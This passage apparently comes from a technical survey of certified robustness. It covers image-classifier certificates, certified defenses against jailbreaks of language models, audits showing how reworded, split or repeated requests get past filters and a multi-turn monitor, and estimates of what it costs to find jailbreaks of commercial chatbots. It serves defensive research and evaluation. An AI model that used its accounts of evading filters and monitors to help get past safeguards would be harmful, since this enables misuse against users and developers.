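|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | about 33 times |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | about 3,300 times |
| 10 million | 0.99999931 | 4.83σ | about 330,000 times |

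The last column compares the certificate with a gradient attack on the original network. At each step, the attack runs the network once, then works backwards through it to find which small change to the picture would do the most damage. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) describes ten steps as a standard choice. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so ten steps take about as much as running the network 30 times.

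This comparison somewhat overstates how much more computation a certificate takes than an attack, because an attack on the smoothed classifier also has to deal with the noise. If the attacker averaged over 100 noisy copies at every step, ten steps would take as much computation as 3,000 runs. A thorough attack can also take more computation than a certificate. To select pictures for the transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP, the designers ran attacks of 100 steps from up to 1,000 starting points. The resulting total of up to 100,000 steps per picture takes about three times the computation of a certificate with 100,000 noisy copies.

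The radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. Doubling it from 3.81σ would take about 5 × 10^14 copies, all in agreement. Unless the vote is nearly unanimous, extra copies hardly help. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 2.29σ, and an unlimited number of copies would raise it only to 2.33σ. The developer can increase σ instead, but more noise makes the pictures harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy.

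*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that classify network traffic. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by 16 to 32 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the conservative Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound probably doesn't explain the whole gap unless the samples were small, since it reduces the certified radius by only 0.04σ in the example above. The gap could also come from the formula, which assumes the worst possible network, and from the test, which used transferred attacks that can be weaker than attacks tuned to the target.

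The small risk of error in each certificate also adds up. With α at 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be invalid on average.

### The price in accuracy

CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, is the usual benchmark for comparing certified robustness with robustness measured by attacks. A common threat model lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255.

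*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 networks trained to resist such attacks with ordinary classifiers. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. The most robust of the 98 networks got 93.6% right, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On average, the robust networks were 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Part of the loss therefore comes from the networks' design and not from the training.

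Requiring proofs reduces accuracy far more. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained for certification at the same 8/255 limit classified 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy was 35.49%, which is the share of pictures that it classified correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved safe from any permitted change. This is about 40 points below the 75.28% measured under attack.

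The two figures come from different networks. A better attack could lower the 75.28%. A better verifier could raise the 35.49%, but only slightly, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on just 1.34% of the pictures when given 1,000 seconds for each. Even with unlimited time, a verifier could not raise the figure above 36.83%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the kind of network that developers have to train to get proofs at all.

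*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains why. Adversarial training uses only the attacks that a search finds, and the resulting networks are hard to verify. Certified training trains the network to perform well on a calculated bound that is at least as bad as any real attack. This makes the network easy to verify, but the network must also guard against errors that no real picture would cause, which usually lowers its accuracy. The best current methods mix the two kinds of training. They use the loose interval bounds because networks trained on tighter bounds have consistently done worse. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training problem harder to optimize.

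Progress at the 8/255 limit has largely stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with equal care and found only modest differences between them. The original interval method was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered most. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same pictures they use for the final test, which inflates published results.

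Smaller changes are much easier to certify. At 2/255, the same design reached 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. A wider version had higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.37%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the pictures. Across six such networks and 60,000 pictures, it ran out of time on 2,994. Those attempts took about 830 hours and produced no result.

A few hard images can account for most of the verification time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the time needed to verify one method's best networks at a perturbation size of 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the comparison between methods stayed the same. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

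### One picture and one kind of change

Certified accuracy summarizes thousands of separate certificates, each for one test picture. It suggests how often a verifier would succeed on similar pictures, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next picture a user sends. That picture needs its own certificate, which takes 100,000 times as much computation as an ordinary answer if the verifier uses 100,000 noisy copies.

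Some certificates do cover every possible input. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses controllers for simple physical systems and requires the property to hold in every state the system can be in. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. But these networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and their developers can define what counts as safe in every state. Nobody can write down the right label for every possible picture, so researchers certify a small region around each of a set of pictures that people have already labeled.

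A certificate also depends on how the threat model measures change. The smoothing radius R limits the overall length of the change, while 8/255 limits each color value separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and an attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 makes a change of length

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

With σ at 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95, so smoothing could not certify any picture against this threat. With σ at 0.5, it could certify a picture only if more than 99.97% of the copies agreed despite the heavy noise, and few pictures are likely to pass that test. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 12.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0.

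Converting the radius lowers certified accuracy much less when the attacker can change fewer numbers. In the network-traffic study, the attacker could change only 14 numbers in one dataset and 25 in the other. For one of the language models, the conversion lowered certified accuracy from 76.2% to 69.4% on the first dataset and from 81.7% to 65.0% on the second.

Some changes fall outside both measures. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many color values by far more than 8/255, although a person would hardly notice. A verifier can handle such a change only if someone first describes it mathematically, and even then the permitted range may have to be tiny. VNN-COMP has a benchmark for camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

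## What can be certified about a language model's resistance to jailbreaks?

The certificates for photographs rely on a measure of distance that roughly matches human judgment. Changing each color value by 8/255, for example, leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat. Text has no comparable measure. Researchers have certified defenses against attackers who add or replace a few tokens, and they have estimated how often models fail in randomly drawn conversations. None of these certificates covers an attacker who can reword a request freely.

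### Why text is harder than images

The distance between two texts is usually measured by the number of tokens that differ, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. This number is a poor measure of how much the meaning differs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* that "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake" differ by one token. If a certificate guaranteed that the model would refuse the first request and every prompt within one token of it, the model would have to refuse the second request too. An attacker can also reword the first request so that almost every token changes but the meaning doesn't. A radius large enough to cover the rewording would also cover countless harmless requests.

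It is also harder to define what to certify for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a chatbot can answer a harmful request in many ways. Ideally, a developer would certify that the whole answer is safe, but Chen and colleagues warn that their method may not give a useful bound for this. They could instead certify that the answer doesn't begin with "Sure", which many automated attacks aim for, but an attacker could aim for a different opening. They settle for certifying a detector that flags harmful prompts.

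"Harmful" has no formal definition either. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that must judge what a text means or does, rather than which words it contains. When the text is a program, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can always tell whether a program is malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice.

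They also prove a limit on filters that read only outputs, even when those outputs have limited length. If a user can tell the model to encode its answers with a rule the filter doesn't know, any harmless-looking output could be a harmful one in encoded form, so the filter would have to block everything or nothing. The result depends on counting a text as forbidden whenever the user might be able to decode it into something harmful. It doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer, since the user has to give the model the encoding rule somewhere.

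### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A filter can judge every text correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each have an ordinary purpose. In their example, a user asks for the components of malicious software in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Each component is acceptable on its own, and the filter has no information about the other conversations.

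In the notation of the first section, B(x) is false for every input the user sends, and the harm comes from the combination. To verify the system against this attack, a developer would have to define B for sets of conversations, which greatly increases the number of cases to check. A million harmless requests can form about 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three.

The attack is limited because the user needs to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that supplies single letters on request reveals nothing, since the user must already know the text to put them in order. Splitting a task is therefore more useful to an expert than to a novice, although the model may also help plan how to split it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A developer could also restrict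 users to a list of approved prompts and check every combination in advance, but this would take a great deal of work and make the chatbot far less useful.

### Erase-and-check

The first certified defense against jailbreaks avoids the problem of meaning by considering only attacks that add tokens to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses an ordinary filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt and on copies of it with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

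Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request P, and an attacker appends 12 tokens of gibberish that would normally fool it. One of the copies has exactly those 12 tokens erased. This copy is P, so the filter flags it. The same argument works for any added text α of up to d tokens, where d is the largest number of tokens the procedure erases:

Pr[erase-and-check blocks P + α] ≥ Pr[filter flags P]

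To certify the system, the developer only has to measure how often the filter catches plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured a catch rate of 92% for a filter based on Llama 2, an open chat model, and 100% on 120 test requests for DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier they trained for the task. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 filter calls cover all of the roughly 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes.

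The number of calls rises steeply when the attacker has more choice about where to add tokens. For one inserted block, the procedure must try every position and length. A block of length l can start at 101 − l places in a 100-token prompt, which adds up to 1,810 blocks for lengths from 1 to 20. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the procedure must try every possible set of them. The table gives the totals for a prompt that has 100 tokens when it reaches the filter, including the attacker's additions:

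| What the attacker may add | Filter calls | Growth with prompt length n and limit d |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | d |
| One inserted block of up to 20 tokens | 1,811 | nd |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,751 | n^d |
| Up to 20 scattered tokens | about 7 × 10^20 | n^d |

At a million per second, the calls in the last row would take about 22 million years. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so a developer might reasonably accept the guarantee for blocks alone. The researchers also tried checking a random 30% of the copies. This caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in their test, but it provides no certificate, because it may skip the copy from which exactly the attack's tokens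 were erased.

More calls also mean more false alarms, because a single wrong flag blocks a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, independently each time, it would block 2% of harmless prompts with 21 calls and 84% with 1,811. Real errors are not independent, and DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included partly erased safe prompts. But Lin, Niu and colleagues later found, in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), that erase-and-check lowered the score of Vicuna, a small open model, from 38.1% to 19.3% on a test of following ordinary instructions.

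The certificate covers only what an attacker adds to a request that the filter detects. It doesn't cover a reworded request that the filter misses, because erasing tokens can't restore the original wording.

### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that jailbreaks produced by automated search often stop working after a few typing errors. Their defense, *SmoothLLM*, adapts randomized smoothing to chatbots. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and generates a response to every copy. A classifier then labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the responses with the majority label.

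The certificate assumes that the attack consists of a suffix and that the suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If s is the probability that the jailbreak fails on one altered copy, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ (N choose t) sᵗ(1 − s)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

This is the chance that the jailbreak fails on at least half of the copies. When s is well above ½, a few copies are enough to bring it close to 1.

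In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two open 7-billion-parameter models and found that it does not hold. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters were changed, but their success rate never reached zero. They therefore replaced "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". In their worked example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defense changes 24 of the prompt's characters at random. They set k to 6 and ε to 0.05 based on the success rates measured for Llama 2, and they recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee.

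On average, ten of the 24 changes fall in the suffix, and the probability that at least six do is 0.978. Therefore s is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. The formula then gives a success probability of 98.6% for three copies and more than 99.99% for ten.

These figures are only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which is an average over many attacks. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case the vote works as calculated. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives almost any change. The vote would then fail against that suffix no matter how many copies the defender used, and an attacker would look for such a suffix. The fitted curve also flattens out at 1.3%, so a developer could not reduce ε to 1% by choosing a larger k.

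Changing characters works poorly against fluent jailbreaks, which people can read despite typing errors, and so can models. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that keep the meaning. Lin and colleagues combine both ideas in DR-Smoothing, which first damages each copy and then rewrites it as normal text. They also prove a condition for any defense of this kind. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

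s ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and a 95% target, each copy needs at least an 89% chance of producing a refusal. The theorem doesn't show that any particular attack meets this condition, and the experiments suggest that many don't. An attack that met it should succeed at most about 5% of the time. On Vicuna, DR-Smoothing cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes from 95.2% to 0%. Against PAIR, in which a second language model writes fluent jailbreaks, it cut the rate from 98% to 20%, or to 22% when PAIR could tune its prompts against the defense. A newer attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, still succeeded 38% of the time.

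DR-Smoothing with ten copies rewrites the prompt ten times and generates ten responses, which took 7.7 seconds per query, compared with 0.7 for the undefended model. With two copies, it took 1.6 seconds and stopped gibberish suffixes almost as well. DR-Smoothing also kept more of the model's usefulness than SmoothLLM. Vicuna scored 36.7% on the instruction test with DR-Smoothing, 19.8% with SmoothLLM and 38.1% with no defense.

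### How small the certified changes are

Chen and colleagues set upper and lower bounds on worst-case robustness. For the upper bound, they attacked with full access to the model's weights, appending 20 optimized tokens to each harmful request. They tested four defenses that involve no randomness, including a filter for unnatural text and warnings added to the prompt, on three open models. Robustness was 0% in every case but one, where it was 2%. Their attack improved on an existing one mainly by ensuring that the text split into the same tokens during the search as in the final test. That correction alone lowered measured robustness by more than 30 points for most of these defenses, so the higher robustness measured earlier was partly due to a flaw in the attack.

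Defenses that use randomness remained 62% to 88% robust under the same attack. Chen and colleagues consider these figures far too optimistic, because the randomness interferes with the attacker's search, which may miss a suffix that works.

The lower bound is the share of noisy copies that a smoothed detector must still flag after an attack. Suppose the defense makes each copy by hiding each token with probability 10%, and the attacker replaces two tokens. In 1% of the copies, both replaced tokens are hidden, so these copies look the same as they would without the attack. The other 99% contain at least one of the attacker's tokens, and in the worst case the detector misses all of them. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, it is therefore guaranteed to flag only 1% of the copies after the attack. To certify resistance to two-token replacements, the developer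 must block any prompt for which the detector flags 1% of the copies, which requires a detector that almost never flags harmless text.

To handle other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues treat the worst case as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses among items with different weights and values. Each noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that adding noise to the original prompt produces it, and its value is the same probability for the attacked prompt. The worst detector flags a set of texts with the required total weight and the lowest possible total value. The knapsack argument plays the same role as the Neyman–Pearson argument for images, and it gives the best guarantee possible when one knows only how often the detector flags noisy copies of the original.

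The certified changes are tiny, averaging 2.02 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the detector, and 3.84 characters for the noise that SmoothLLM uses. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a detector with human judgment would reach only 2.12 tokens and 4.04 characters on these requests, because changing a few words can make a short request harmless. A better detector would therefore hardly help here, though they found more room for improvement on longer requests. Against suffixes, a detector based on Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41 tokens, about a third of the length that attackers normally use.

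Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger average certified radius of 14.6 tokens in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method repeatedly shows the model a random 70% of the user's tokens and takes a majority vote. They used 100,000 of these noisy copies for each certificate and about 450 hours of GPU time in total.

The certificate is not valid at this setting. If the attacker changes one token, only 30% of the copies hide it, and in the worst case the attacker controls the other 70% of the votes. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide every changed token. The proof correctly requires the winning answer to lead by more than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the proof requires a lead of more than 140 percentage points, which is impossible. Even with the incorrect formula, 100,000 copies could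 certify at most 7 tokens, so the error does not account for the reported 14.6.

A valid certificate needs ρ above ½, so the defense must hide more than half of the tokens to certify even one change. If it showed the model only 10% of the tokens, it could certify up to about 6 changes, but at that setting the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of an automated suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when the model saw 70% of the tokens. The error in the theorem doesn't affect that result, but the result is evidence about only one attack, not a certificate.

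### Testing the assumptions on reworded requests

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit published in August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested what happens when attackers ignore the limits that these certificates set. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, mostly from public sources. They ran these against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using six defenses with their standard settings. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense should do if its assumption failed.

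For erase-and-check, they predicted that erasing more text would make no difference, because a role-play prompt can't be split into a harmful request and a removable suffix. The attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether the procedure erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The success rate was 13.33% without any defense, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with semantic smoothing. The jailbreaks were not tuned to any defense, so a capable attacker could probably do better.

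The averages combine very different results. Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any defense, so nearly all the successes came from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Pratap and colleagues emphasize that SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, and suggest that the random characters weakened the model's refusals. That could be true, but the evidence is weak. They compared 30 pairs of models and defenses without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some of the other differences look like noise. For example, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, which is designed only to block prompts and should not make a model more willing to answer. The audit is stronger evidence that these defenses gave little protection than that they did harm.

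Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor designed for split requests. It scores the conversation after every turn and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence of harm crosses a threshold. They spread each harmful task over four turns, and 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor missed 87.9% of these and raised false alarms in 15.1% of the other conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn jailbreak, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. Pratap and colleagues used their own rule for accumulating evidence because the original work doesn't specify one, so their result doesn't directly contradict the 93% success rate reported for the original monitor on a different benchmark. The monitor also had access to every part of each request, which it wouldn't have if a user spread the parts over several conversations.

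### Certificates over a distribution of conversations

A developer who can't describe every rewording can still test a random sample and count the failures. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations about chemical and biological weapons and about cybercrime. It uses 68 harmful goals, each with 100 related but less harmful questions. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, so five turns allow up to 10^10 sequences per goal.

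They then defined several ways to sample conversations at random. One picks questions independently and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text. Another follows a chain of related questions that ends close to the harmful goal. A third moves closer to the goal when the model answers and backs away when it refuses. For each goal and sampling method, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the chance of a harmful answer.

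For DeepSeek-R1, the median interval for cybercrime conversations with jailbreak texts was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval for chemical and biological weapons was 0.1% to 10.6%, which is what the method gives when one of 50 conversations is harmful. Because these are medians, some goals were worse. With only 50 samples, the method is much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. Even if none of the 50 conversations had been harmful, the upper limit would have been 7.1%, or about 700 million of 10 billion equally likely conversations.

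As with the 50 switches, taking more samples lowers this limit but does not make it a worst-case guarantee. Wang and colleagues accept this, arguing that some harmful conversation exists for every large language model, so a worst-case test would fail them all and couldn't show which are safer.

The limit also depends on how the researchers sample the conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the typical interval was 3% to 21% for independent questions with jailbreak texts and 20% to 47% for chains of related questions that ended near the goal. The model would look several times safer to a developer who had tested only the independent questions.

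### What a developer would learn

Consider a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons. The methods in this section would provide the following:

| Method | Computation | What the developer would learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check for suffixes | 21 filter calls per prompt | If the filter catches a request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can hide it | Whether the filter catches the same request in other words |
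| SmoothLLM with the certificate of Kumarappan and Mehrotra | 10 responses per prompt | How often the vote stops suffixes that are as fragile as the tested ones | Whether the next attack is equally fragile |
| DR-Smoothing | 10 rewrites and 10 responses per prompt | The vote is at least 95% reliable if each copy has an 89% chance of a refusal | Which attacks leave the chance that high |
| Smoothed detector of Chen and colleagues | Many noisy copies per prompt | No replacement of about two tokens gets a typical short request past the detector | Whether larger changes do |
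| Sampled conversations | 50 conversations per goal and way of drawing, repeated when the model changes | A range for the failure rate in conversations drawn in a stated way | Whether rare failures exist, and how an attacker's choices would change the rate |

Erase-and-check for suffixes is the easiest of these to justify. It takes 21 runs of a small classifier and is guaranteed to rule out a family of automated attacks, however good the attacker's search is. To learn about rewordings, the developer would have to sample them, for instance by having another model paraphrase each request, and could then certify only how often those paraphrases get through.

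## What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

None of the certificates described above covers an attacker who can reword a request freely, so protection against that attacker depends on how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. Researchers have measured that work in arithmetic operations, dollars and messages sent. The results vary with the model, the attack, and what the researchers count as an attempt and as a success.

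### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues use a risk-compute curve to describe how much computation an attack takes. They run the attack on 200 harmful requests and limit the number of steps on each. After every step, a judge (a language model with 8 billion parameters) classifies the reply as safe or unsafe, and the attack on that request stops once a reply is classified as unsafe. Each step limit, from one to ten, gives one point on the curve. The horizontal axis shows the average number of operations used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

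The cost at which the curve first reaches 50% serves as a single price. It is an average over all the requests, including the failures, so the attacker pays up to twice as much per success. The table gives this price, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models:

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting by a second model | Templates | Success after ten steps (gradient / templates) |
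|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% / 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% / 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% / 94% |

The price of the gradient attack rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the price of the templates rises only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against gradient attacks but hardly at all against templates. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a larger model takes more computation to run even if it is no harder to break.

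Each token takes about 15 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. If the gradient attack had needed the same number of steps against both, its total computation would have risen about 15-fold at most. It rose 20-fold, so the attack needed more steps against the largest model.

Results from another model give a rough idea of how much longer. Every attack eventually succeeded on every request against the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 from before any safety training. The gradient attack reached 50% success at 59.3 trillion operations per request. Each request takes at least one step, so one step against a model of this size uses at most that many operations. The 400 trillion operations for the largest Qwen model are then about seven steps per request, and a similar calculation gives two or three steps for the smallest. By this estimate, the 20-fold increase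 comes from about three times as many steps and about seven times as much computation per step. The estimate is rough, partly because the text lengths given in the paper imply more operations per step than some of its totals allow.

For templates, counting the judge's operations obscures most of the increase. Ten replies from the smallest model take at most about 3 trillion operations, so judging must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. The judge is the same size whatever the target, and an attacker who judges the replies personally doesn't need it. If Ehghaghi and colleagues had counted only the target's operations, the compute for templates would probably have risen at least 15-fold too. Templates needed one or two steps against the smallest model and two or three against the largest. Size therefore gives somewhat more protection against the gradient attack than against templates, but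 the difference is much smaller than the one between 20-fold and 2.8-fold.

Training can change the amount of computation needed to find a jailbreak as much as model size does. After Tulu 3's first stage of training, on example conversations, the gradient attack and the rewriting attack each succeeded on fewer than half of the requests, and templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% success. In the final version described earlier, which had two further stages of training, templates needed about half as much computation, and the other two attacks also passed 50%. The amount of computation also depends on the subject of the request. For a small Qwen model with extra safety training, templates needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

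The judge's errors make some jailbreaks look easier to find than they are. In one of the paper's examples, ten rounds of rewriting turned a request about illegal downloads into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the ordinary answer as a successful jailbreak.

All these attacks are cheap. The gradient attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request, which costs at most 5 cents if a GPU rents for $1 an hour. At these prices, a 20-fold difference in computation hardly matters to an attacker. However, the targets were small open models without filters.

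### Asking again

The simplest attack is to repeat the request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one that refuses once may comply later. In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues published Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many copies of a request with small random changes, such as altered capitalization. The share of requests for which every copy failed fell roughly as a fixed power of the number of copies, a pattern called a power law.

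The share of requests whose first k replies are all safe falls more slowly with k than one might expect. If each reply to a request is safe with probability p, independently of the others, then k replies are all safe with probability p^k, which falls exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes the slower decline to variation in p between requests. The overall share is the average of p^k over all the requests. The easy requests break early, so the later decline depends on the hard ones that remain.

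The table shows the share of requests still unbroken in three invented cases, which differ only in how the chance of an unsafe reply varies between requests:

| Replies per request | 5% for every request | Spread evenly from 0% to 10% | Spread evenly from 1% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 0.00004% |

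The first two cases have the same average and look almost identical after ten replies. After 1,000, the attacker has broken every request in the first case, but one in a hundred is still unbroken in the second, because some requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on each reply. In the third case, even the best-protected request has a 1% chance of being broken on each reply, so the curve eventually falls exponentially.

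Halder and colleagues prove a general version. For large k, the unbroken share is approximately

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

where C is a constant and e^(−μ) is the highest value that p approaches for any request. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. The exponent ν is larger when such requests are rarer. In the second case above, ν is 1, so the attacker needs ten times as many replies to cut the unbroken share to a tenth. If a filter always blocks a certain share of the requests, both μ and ν are 0 and the curve levels off at that share.

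Halder and colleagues tested this on small open models from the Llama and OLMo families. Without an attack, success followed the power law. When they added an optimized suffix to each request, the share of requests that had not yet broken a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell much faster than a power law. Results for a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law even under attack. They suggest that this holds for stronger models generally, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few models.

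An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request can't rely on the average curve. A request with a 5% chance of succeeding on each try takes 20 tries on average, while one with a one-in-a-million chance takes a million. A suffix or better prompt that raises the lowest chances can therefore save far more than cheaper queries would.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks for leading commercial models in July 2026. The 67 techniques in their toolkit come mostly from published papers, public code and online forums. They include 23 ways of presenting a request, 21 additions such as an assigned role, 17 ways of encoding or converting the request, and 6 follow-up messages. The researchers tested the 1,000 random and 500 expert variants mentioned earlier.

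The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions and half openly harmful in purpose. Running 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers tested in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
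| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage took only 60,000 attempts per model, and most variants against most models went no further. A variant that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
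| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. For each of the other two models, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

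The tester mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random variants, but more efficiently. Random and expert variants tended to do well in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The tester did better by leaving out techniques that don't help and reusing the few that do. The expert variants were not tuned to any particular model, so an expert who focused on one could probably do better still.

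FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology against Grok 4.5.

Biology may look safer than it is, because the automated graders missed 20 of the 60 true biological jailbreaks in the sample that people also labeled. At that rate, a perfect biological jailbreak would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate for any particular jailbreak could be lower, and ten expert variants did pass the biology test against the older Grok 4.3. Filters also contributed to biology's apparent safety by blocking more than 80% of the plain biological requests to Grok 4.5, and nearly all of those to Gemini, before the model produced any text.

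### What the dollar figures include

The simple average suits someone who runs the whole campaign and keeps every jailbreak it finds. A real attacker may need only one, and can stop there, but will want to know that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker of this kind, who tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Any variant that survives gets a longer test, for a total of 103 attempts. The expected cost is

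price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × allowance for duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a tenth of the variants survive the first test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant, which cost $1.75. If one variant in 50 is universal, the search costs about $88. The last factor raises the cost when the successful variants are very similar, because the attacker is then looking for one weakness instead of several.

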